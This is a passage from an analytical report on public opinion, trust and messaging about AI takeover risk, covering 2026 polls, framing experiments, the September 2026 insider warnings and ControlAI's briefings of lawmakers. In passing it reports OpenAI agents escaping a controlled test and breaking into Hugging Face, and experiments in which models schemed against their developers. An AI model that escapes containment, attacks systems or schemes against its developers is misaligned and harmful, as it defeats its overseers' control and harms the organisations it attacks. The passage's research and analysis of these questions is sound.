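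Critics' accusations seem to vary with their politics. Left-wing magazines such as Jacobin often call the warnings marketing, while right-wing critics more often suspect a bid for favourable rules. Obsolete notes that Republicans such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance have taken up versions of an argument that critics on the left made popular. After the resignations of September 2026, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objected that left-leaning critics were reflexively dismissing the warnings as scare tactics. It cited Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about AI's abilities, who thought Jacob Coxon was exaggerating what AI would soon do but still found his account plausible. Marcus has nothing to sell by calling AI powerful, so his partial agreement is harder to dismiss as marketing.

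Company leaders have trouble sounding credible whether they promise benefits or warn of danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that people who hear that today's AI will transform their lives doubt it because of their own experience, while those who hear that tomorrow's AI will be dangerous ask why the companies are racing to build it. Engagious found similar disbelief when it tested a script in favour of fast AI development. Participants rejected many of its promises about health, food and the economy, and didn't accept that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

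The writer Ioan Marc Jones thinks the warnings make this distrust worse. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), published by a British campaign against AI companies, he claims that people no longer know what to believe and may conclude that executives are covering up everyday harms. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* suggests nearly the reverse, that people took the warnings at face value and disliked the companies for them. Both predict falling trust, but only Jones expects people to stop believing in the danger. Neither provides data. The overlap in Quinnipiac's poll between people who fear AI and people who distrust its leaders fits Capital Brief's account better. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has denied responsibility for the public's gloom but admitted that the industry has a problem with trust.

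### Experiments that change the messenger

The natural way to test who is believed is to give everyone the same warning about AI takeover and randomly vary the speaker. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, whether the speakers are company leaders, former employees, politicians, generals or clergy.

The closest study of AI tested messages about its energy use rather than takeover. Brodeur and colleagues attributed each paragraph to either a scientist or a news outlet. On their 200-point scale, the gloomy paragraph lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The hopeful one raised them by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. The source made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, how much people preferred a refrigerator without AI, and with so many comparisons,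 that difference could easily be due to chance.

The messenger may still matter. Both versions relied on scientists' authority, since the journalist in the news version was reporting what scientists had found, and neither speaker had anything obvious to gain. The dispute about company leaders is over their motives, so a comparison between two fairly neutral sources can't settle it.

Brodeur and colleagues cite one experiment that tried a wider range of speakers. Hafner and colleagues used four messengers, who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, to encourage greener home heating. The messenger made no difference, but the framing of the message had a substantial effect. The speaker may matter more for warnings about AI takeover, because people can't check those warnings the way they can check many claims about boilers against their own bills.

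*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* varied the author of a warning about AI, but only for experts. A computer assigned each expert one of four texts. They were by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy, whose famous warning is mostly about other technologies; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and a Wired journalist, whose article did not mention existential risk. Each text made a different argument, so even a large difference between the groups could have come from the arguments rather than the names.

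The dial tests by Engagious have a similar problem. The Hugging Face story worked better than company leaders' warnings, but it replaced the speakers with a real event. It may have worked better because people don't need to trust an executive to accept that an AI system broke into another company, though they still have to trust whoever reports it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a randomised experiment from December 2025 in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for AI rules. Proposals by government authorities won about 3 percentage points more often than proposals by technology firms. Proposals to protect people's safety won 12 points more often than proposals to promote innovation, so the purpose of a rule mattered about four times as much as its author. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by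 firms. The experiment didn't test warnings, but it suggests that people who distrust the companies may still accept a safety measure that a company proposes.

### Could campaigners tell people that experts agree?

Climate campaigners often tell people that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Because this message relies on a whole profession, it might avoid the suspicion people have of a single executive. No experiment seems to have tested an equivalent for AI takeover, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be, because AI researchers' estimates of the risk vary so widely. Learning how much they disagree might worry someone who thought all experts dismissed the danger and reassure someone who thought they all expected doom.

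Americans' opinions of climate scientists are also much more partisan than their opinions of AI scientists. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on a five-point scale. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.28 points in 2025. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in opinions of climate scientists, but only 2% for AI scientists. If a climate communication study finds that conservatives reject a message from climate scientists, that therefore doesn't mean they would reject one from AI scientists. Worry about AI has become more partisan since that survey, so the gap for AI scientists may have grown.

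Health research at least shows that trust sometimes matters for what people do. Bullock and colleagues cite studies from the COVID-19 pandemic in which trust in government and perceived risk had small to moderate links with precautions against the disease. But people in a pandemic know someone who has been ill, and health officials can point to earlier outbreaks, whereas there has been no AI takeover to use as an example. That might make trust more important, or it might mean that even a trusted speaker fails to convince.

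### Trust, fear and support for regulation

A survey that measures trust, perceived risk and policy views can show which of them are correlated. Bullock and colleagues asked about policies to slow down AI development and policies to ban certain AI, such as systems smarter than humans. They measured perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements, one about human extinction and three about harm to oneself, to Americans and to future generations.

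The table shows how strongly each attitude is associated with policy support, holding constant the other attitudes and traits such as age, sex and income. A figure of 0.49 means that people one standard deviation higher on perceived risk are 0.49 standard deviations higher on support. A standard deviation, which measures how widely answers are spread, is about 1.6 points on the seven-point scales for both risk and support, so 0.49 is about three-quarters of a point.

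| Attitude | Slowing AI down | Banning some advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government on AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear link |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk is by far the factor most strongly linked to support for both policies. Trust in government is also linked to more support, as one might expect, since people who think officials are incompetent have less reason to give them more power.

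That figure is positive only after adjusting for other attitudes. In the raw data, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust companies and AI systems. Suppose that in the invented state with the licensing bill, 600 adults distrust AI companies and 400 trust them.

| | Distrust government | Trust government |
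|---|---|---|
| Distrust companies | 350 of 500 support the bill (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Trust companies | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Everyone | 380 of 600 (63%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

In both rows, people who trust the government are 10 points more likely to support the bill. In the state as a whole, they are 13 points less likely to support it, because most of them also trust the companies. A campaigner who looked only at the statewide figure might wrongly conclude that trust in government reduces support for the bill.

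The link with trust may also be specific to one survey. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people across seven countries who saw AI as risky were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, but neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government made a significant difference. The results may differ partly because the surveys asked about different policies. Almost everyone can agree that AI needs some regulation, but slowing it down or banning it is more drastic, and people who trust the companies have more reason to object. Bullock and colleagues also counted the belief that governments are able to regulate AI as part of trust in government, which makes their measure closer to a view about policy. When they used only the question about trust, the link with slowing AI down fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

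Neither survey shows what warnings do to trust. In the American survey, people who saw more risk trusted companies less (a correlation of −0.39). They may have heard a warning, become afraid and blamed the companies. They may already have distrusted large companies and so been readier to believe that a new product was dangerous. Or they may have lost a job to automation and come to dislike everything about AI. All three would produce the same correlation, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't test cause and effect. Adjusting for income or politics doesn't reveal the order of events.

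The Harvard audience became more worried after hearing Nate Soares, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports changes in perceived risk, confidence and priorities, not in trust. A better study would randomly assign people to hear a warning from a company leader, the same warning from a professor, or a talk on another subject, and then ask how much they trust companies, scientists and the government. In one version, the leader could also call for a law that would cost the company money. If listeners believed the leader more in that version, it would suggest that people discount the plain warning as advertising.

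## What happened to opinion when insiders' warnings spread in September 2026?

In September 2026, insiders at AI companies warned of human extinction. Their warnings became national news in the United States, and pollsters asked about them within days. The warnings came soon after a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, the attack that Engagious described in its dial tests. According to The Straits Times, neither company knew about the attack at first.

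Early in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that the post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in favour of slowing the development of new models. The Blaze reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed the industry should slow down.

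President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and argued that China would gain from an American slowdown. On 19 September he announced plans for a government AI force. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, sided with those giving the warnings. She told the European Parliament that if the developers were clear about the danger, Europe should be clear too.

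In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The poll is a better measure of how many people heard the warnings than view counts on X, where one person can account for several views.

### The September polls

The quickest poll was Politico's, for which Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Many of the 17% probably chose the top of the scale to express alarm. Taken literally, their answer would make one American in six about as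 pessimistic as Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Public First also asked people to choose between two positions. 48% said AI is already good enough and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% said development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Harris voters favoured the pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were nearly evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. Neither position suited people who wanted AI to improve, but more slowly. That may have been a common view, because CBS News found in the same week that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

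About half of respondents thought the AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet Quinnipiac's poll found that most Americans have little or no trust in these leaders.

Politico had Public First ask the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, states that 45% to 51% supported a pause, depending on the country, while 31% to 40% supported continuing. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Across these five countries and the United States, an average of 12% said that AI would almost certainly do so. The American figure was 17%, so the other five must have averaged about 11%.

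Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same poll, describes a panic spreading from Silicon Valley across the West, with a majority of adults wanting a pause. Support for a pause reached 51% only in Britain, and with a margin of error of 2.2 points, even that may not be a majority. The poll also can't show that panic was spreading, because Public First polled each country only once.

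In its September poll, Reuters/Ipsos asked more directly about slowing AI development, and 55% said it would be a good thing, 13% said it would be bad, and about a third were unsure or didn't answer. When asked to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead.

### Is a rise of three points a rise?

None of those figures shows a change, because each comes from a single poll. But Reuters/Ipsos had repeated one question since March, on whether AI has a positive or negative effect on society. The share answering "negative" rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. Someone might attribute that rise to the warnings.

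The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had about as many, the standard error of the difference between the two is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 3.8 points. The true margin is probably a little wider, because pollsters weight their samples. Reuters/Ipsos gives a margin of 3 points for the September poll, and two polls with that margin give about 4.2 points for the difference (√(3² + 3²)).

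The rise is smaller than either margin. Even if opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would differ by three points or more about 12% of the time. But the polls don't show that opinion stood still either, since they are consistent with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed roughly 2,000 people in each poll to bring the margin down to three points.

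### Comparing answers before and after the warnings

Two larger Reuters/Ipsos polls give better evidence. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that the first surveyed 4,446 adults in August 2025. The second surveyed 4,506, including 3,526 registered voters, over six days ending on 5 October 2026. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of voters in the second poll said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. The share in August 2025 was roughly the same.

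This question is unusually close to takeover, since it mentions both loss of control and the future of humanity. The polls were also large enough to detect a change of about three points, and they did detect a change on another question, where the share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57%.

Concern in YouGov's series was slightly higher in the spring of 2026 than in the summer of 2025, so a large fall after August 2025 is unlikely. Concern may still have fallen somewhat before the warnings brought it back up.

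Other comparisons seem to show people becoming less cautious after the warnings. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May 2026, 71% of Americans told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast*). In October, 64% said so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

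The table also includes a poll by a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until companies could prove it safe. The institute organised the 2023 letter demanding a pause, so it had an interest in a high figure.

| View | Before September 2026 | After the warnings | Same pollster and question? | Reported by |
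|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | About 62% of voters, August 2025 | 62% of voters, October | Yes | CNA |
| AI has a negative effect on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September | Yes | The Straits Times |
| Careful or safe development matters more than getting ahead | About 80% of voters, December 2025 | 73%, September | No | Balara; The Straits Times |
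| AI is developing too fast | 71%, May 2026 | 64%, October | No | Tech Newsday; Ortutay and Sanders |
| Companies should pause development | Just under two-thirds, autumn 2025 (campaign group's poll) | 48%, September | No | Future of Life Institute; Anadolu Agency |

Support for caution falls by 7 to about 17 points in the last three rows, but a simpler explanation than the warnings backfiring is that the questions differed. The Future of Life Institute asked about a pause until AI was proven safe, which sounds temporary and sensible, while Politico's version required people to agree that AI was already good enough. For the same reason, a large apparent rise between two different questions would have been weak evidence that the warnings had worked.

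### What else could have changed people's minds?

Even if concern did rise a little in September, a recent attack by AI agents on a real company could also explain it. Details of the attack were still coming out in mid-September, and participants in the Engagious dial tests had found that story more convincing than warnings from company leaders. The effects of the attack and the warnings are hard to separate, because news of rogue agents makes a warning about losing control more believable, and the warning makes people notice the news.

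The election campaign was another possible cause. Candidates spent the autumn attacking the data centres that run AI, and voters who kept hearing that the centres raise electricity bills might have come to think worse of AI without thinking about extinction.

Opinion was also worsening before Coxon resigned. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. If the decline continued at the same pace, opinion would have been somewhat worse in September than in August anyway.

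None of these causes seems to have had much effect on how many people think AI could endanger humanity. That share barely moved between August 2025 and October 2026, a period that includes the hacking, the warnings and most of the campaign, so the warnings probably changed it by a few points at most. This fits the Zurich experiments, where reading five headlines about extinction shifted ratings only slightly.

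The warnings may still have had an effect that this question could not detect. About six in ten voters had already agreed that AI could risk humankind's future, and the warnings might have turned vague agreement into firm belief without changing anyone's answer. They might also have made people care more about the issue. In June, only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll had named AI as one of their top two issues. Repeating that question after the warnings would have been a better test of their effect than asking again whether the danger exists.

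### Opinion in October

Concern did not fade in the first weeks. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans said human extinction was a high risk of AI's growth, the smallest share for any risk that The Pulse of NH lists. Hacking of secure computer systems came first at 73%, followed by the loss of many jobs at 65%, and economic inequality was at 54%. In Politico's poll a month earlier, 37% had called the destruction of humanity a significant risk or almost certain, but the questions were worded too differently for the gap to show that people were calming down.

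The same poll found that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Most of them probably had everyday dependence in mind, such as being unable to write a letter unaided, but such dependence is also a mild form of the gradual loss of control that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe. The gap between the parties was also smaller, with 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans seeing a high risk, compared with 40% and 24% for extinction.

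Overall, 57% in the October poll called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. That 57% is 18 points higher than the 39% who told Reuters/Ipsos in September that AI's effect was negative. But half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents chose neither side, while almost everyone in the October poll chose one.

Takeover risk drew more concern when pollsters asked what the government should do. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers. Only about half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which was Trump's main reason for not slowing down. However, people rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between control and jobs. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which made people choose,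 jobs did much better than existential risk.

### Did the warnings affect the midterms?

AI mattered in the 3 November elections, but mostly because of data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says the question covered AI as well as data centres. If so, some of those voters may have had the risk of extinction from AI in mind.

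The 56% total is far higher than the 6% in The Argument's June poll, but exit polls that ask about one issue at a time tend to produce high figures because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but ranked below the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

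Voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, ranging from advisory votes to bans. By one count, they sided against the industry on all but one measure. A different tracker listed 33 as passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen still uncounted. Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which their party had not held for decades.

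Few of these votes seem to have been about takeover. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 adults in August, before Coxon resigned, in which 65% opposed having data centres in their own community. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry, and any fear of takeover would presumably be in that group.

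The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest that the issue helped Democrats win. That may be true, but people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat could instead have adopted the candidate's view of data centres, and a single survey isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

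Commentators disagreed about whether voters were also expressing a deeper fear. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, thought data centres stood for people's anxiety about losing their livelihoods to AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, written after the Politico poll, treats fear of extinction and hostility to data centres as two separate kinds of opposition to AI. The August survey fits the second view better, since most of the reasons people gave were local.

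Dossier's *The Midterms and AI's Credibility Problem* blames Amodei for Americans' distrust of the AI industry. Its author, who describes himself as "unapologetically pro-AI", thinks the industry's leaders keep frightening people while racing to sell the product. But his main evidence is a Gallup survey from July, two months before Amodei's essay. In that survey, 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly and 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Amodei's earlier warnings could have contributed to the distrust, but the job figure suggests a more ordinary reason for disliking AI, which is worry about jobs.

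The Reuters/Ipsos poll of early October is consistent with this. It found that 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said so of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%).

### What did legislators do?

Politicians quickly called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, proposed his ban on superintelligence in September, and Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, also wanted federal action.

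Congress passed no AI legislation before the election. The House was in recess until November, and its members had not agreed on a bill. At the end of September, Trump announced voluntary safety principles with six developers, including a promise to work with independent auditors. CNA notes that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. A week later, 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress.

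Most Democrats (80%) and Republicans (61%) favour stricter regulation. That did not make a federal law before the election more likely, because neither the president nor the House leadership had to act before then. Trump did not retreat after the results either, and within days he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

The Congress elected in November does not meet until January 2027. The survey researchers think its Democrats have an electoral reason to regulate AI. Analysts quoted after the election expected tighter oversight rather than broad bans. But if legislators follow the reasons voters gave, they will start with water, noise and electricity bills. A law on those could satisfy most opponents of data centres without making an AI takeover any less likely.

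## Should people who expect a takeover say so plainly?

Some people who expect an AI takeover say so in public. Others talk about nuclear materials or annual safety reports instead, because they think those subjects will get a better hearing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, chose to speak bluntly. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) rejected advice to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and save up credibility. Its staff wrote that they wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it.

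### The case for plain speech

One argument for speaking plainly is that honesty requires it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will take control during her children's lives. Other people's children face the same risk, and their parents can't weigh it if she mentions it only to colleagues. This is a moral argument, so tests of which messages persuade people can't refute it. She can still campaign about chatbots and children if she cares about that issue, as long as she doesn't hide her larger fear when someone asks. She should also share her doubts along with her estimate.

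Another argument for speaking plainly is that listeners notice when a warning doesn't match the speaker's behaviour. Nate Soares makes this argument in MIRI's 2025 post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He describes SB 1047, the 2024 California bill, as more or less a requirement for companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. Politicians who opposed regulation talked about China and about protecting established companies, as they might with any young industry. Soares thinks this was natural, because someone who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for an annual report.

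The legislature passed a weakened version of the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode doesn't show which of them was right.

Soares finds better evidence in the praise for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The drafter admitted that these endorsements were surprising. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI who were asked declined to comment, and his record of whom he had asked "devolved into chaos". The five endorsements show that a frank book can impress serious people, but not that a more cautious book would have impressed fewer.

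The third argument is that people who share a fear may stay silent until someone else speaks. Imagine that 60 members of the invented state's legislature privately fear a takeover. Five will say so without waiting for anyone else, 15 more will speak once five others have, and the remaining 40 will speak once 20 have. The first five bring in the 15, and those 20 bring in the 40. If two of the first five keep quiet, only three people ever speak, even though all 60 still fear a takeover.

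Something like this may have happened in Washington in the autumn of 2026. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi describes a "preference cascade" after Coxon's resignation. He quotes Soares, who had arranged to meet one member of Congress and ended up meeting about six, who asked things like "How much time do we have?" They sound more like people who had just discovered the subject than people who had been hiding their views, so the warnings may have informed legislators rather than freed them to speak.

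Current employees of AI companies are a better example of people staying silent. According to thezvi, they feel pressure from colleagues not to discuss existential risk, and some lack permission to do so. He quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's salience with American voters rose as much in one week as in the whole year before. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

### How small a risk deserves public attention?

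People who think a takeover unlikely could still have a reason to discuss it. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote the earlier reply to Nature, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks the journal's editors overlooked this principle when they called talk of existential risk fearmongering.

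Price starts from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers claimed to aim for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk closer to one in 100. Price thinks we should demand far more safety than that when the danger is to the whole species. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit.

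A one in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. A 5% chance, the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, amounts to 400 million. Even 0.01%, the upper bound of Yann LeCun's estimate, is a thousand times Price's limit of one in 10 million.

Critics can object that this reasoning would let anyone halt anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomical reward for your wallet. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are nowhere near tiny. He accepts that they are rough and disputed, but says this is normal in risk management.

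The argument is a good case against refusing to discuss takeover. It is a weaker guide to how to discuss it, because Price's principle also applies to the side effects of warnings. If loud warnings had even a small chance of speeding up a race to build dangerous AI, campaigners who accept the principle should take that chance seriously too.

### Briefing British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has given legislators frank warnings. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work in Britain, describes the meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). From late 2024 to mid-May 2025, she met members of both houses at Westminster and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About one in three then backed the campaign publicly.

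She found that opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" didn't work well, because a stranger from a campaign group has no authority to say it. Instead she showed parliamentarians the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and let them read the list of signatories. She explained that developers grow AI systems from data rather than writing them line by line, and so don't understand them well. She described experiments in which AI models had schemed against their developers. She pointed out that makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to demonstrate safety first. She also brought polls and newspaper articles to show that voters cared.

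García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. More than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign. Early on, several staff and MPs told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

Her results refute the prediction that nobody would sign. Even ten signatures would have been enough to do that, and no control group was necessary. The tally is much weaker evidence that blunt warnings work better than mild ones, partly because the statement is not very blunt. Its first sentence correctly reports that scientists and company leaders have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The rest praises specialised AI, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls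 on the government to keep its promise of binding rules. The statement doesn't mention takeover, and even a member who thought extinction very unlikely could agree with it.

The parliamentarians also chose to meet her, and García Martínez doesn't report how many she invited. There was no randomly assigned control group that got a briefing about deepfakes or jobs instead. She was evaluating her own work, though outsiders can at least check the public signatures.

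*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a later assessment by lgonza and a co-author, has similar problems. It counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and puts the success rate per meeting at about 48.5%. At that rate, 160 meetings would yield 78 signatures, so perhaps 47 people signed without being persuaded in a meeting. The assessment also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. One of them, Zero Hour, recruited 246 parliamentarians for its climate and nature bill in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI recruited about 94 a year. But lgonza and the co-author chose the comparisons, and they disclose that they belong to a community that works with ControlAI. They think further funding for ControlAI would be among the best uses of money for people worried about extinction.

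García Martínez also thinks the campaign began to spread by itself after 40 or 50 supporters, as colleagues introduced one another. The growth in supporters fits this only until December 2025. ControlAI gained about 11 a month between mid-May 2025, when it had roughly 25, and December, when Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported more than 100. From December to May it gained only about five a month, and at the end of July Fortune (2026) still put the total at "more than 125". Perhaps the most receptive members had already signed.

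Some supporters have gone beyond signing, and the briefings changed what some parliamentarians were willing to say in public. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, told the House of Lords that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity, and thanked ControlAI for its help with the speech (Hansard, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. The briefings have not yet changed the law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, bills of this kind very rarely become law, and the government had maintained that existing rules were enough.

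### Will people dismiss the warning, or remember it when nothing happens?

The most familiar argument for restraint is that takeover sounds like science fiction, so a campaigner who raises it may lose the audience for everything else. MIRI itself accepts that its staff may be "discounted or uninvited in the short term". There is evidence for this worry. One parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues and the first Engagious dial tests also support it.

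On the other hand, the Hugging Face story seemed to persuade doubters in the later dial tests, and more than 100 parliamentarians were willing to have their names appear alongside the word "extinction". How people speak may also matter. Soares claims that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and come to treat the fear as shameful too. He distinguishes speaking without embarrassment from speaking arrogantly, which he agrees can cause a backlash. His evidence is mostly anecdotes, such as one about a dinner where the other guests cautiously mentioned Iran's nuclear programme and an elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity.

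Warnings that give a date create a different problem. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, people may stop listening to anyone who gives such warnings. No study has measured this for AI. Tornado warnings offer a loose comparison, though they are frequent and local. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the earlier warnings had been false alarms.

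An uneventful decade would barely count against an estimate like Evan Hubinger's of just over 10%. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true risk over ten years is 10% and that it is zero. After ten safe years, the probability that the risk was 10% falls only from 50% to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). The public may not reason this way, since headlines tend to keep the date and drop the probability. A speaker can reduce this problem without being any less frank by always giving both and by saying in advance what would change their mind.

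### Parties and the race

A warning may also become associated with one party, leading the other to reject it. Liberals and conservatives in the United States have diverged on AI, although the gap opened before the insiders' warnings of September 2026. British climate politics shows why this matters to campaigners. The Conservative Environment Network built a group of more than 130 Conservative MPs, and lgonza reports that the 2024 election reduced it to 49.

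In Britain, frank talk about superintelligence has not yet divided the parties. García Martínez expected her meetings to differ by party but found that a member's background mattered more, such as whether they had studied computer science or had a child working in technology. Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members supported Sobel's proposed powers to shut down data centres in an emergency. But neither main British party has built its identity on fast AI development, so American campaigners may find it harder to keep the same message neutral. The claim that candour itself divides the parties is still conjecture.

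Another fear is that talk of AI's power makes people want it. A president who hears that superintelligence could overpower humanity may conclude that his country must build it before China does. Vice President JD Vance gave this worry some support in 2025. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance was set on racing. Soares was encouraged, because Vance was considering the danger instead of treating AI as an ordinary industry.

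The history of AI companies is stronger evidence for the objection than one interview. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic took the danger seriously, and partly for that reason started companies that now compete to build the most powerful systems. But the argument had persuaded those founders years before it reached a mass audience, and we don't know how quickly other companies would have moved without them. By 2026, governments and investors could see what AI could do. They would probably learn little about its power from another public warning, though they might learn something about the risk. We can only guess whether warnings have sped up the race overall.

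### Would the truth cause panic or despair?

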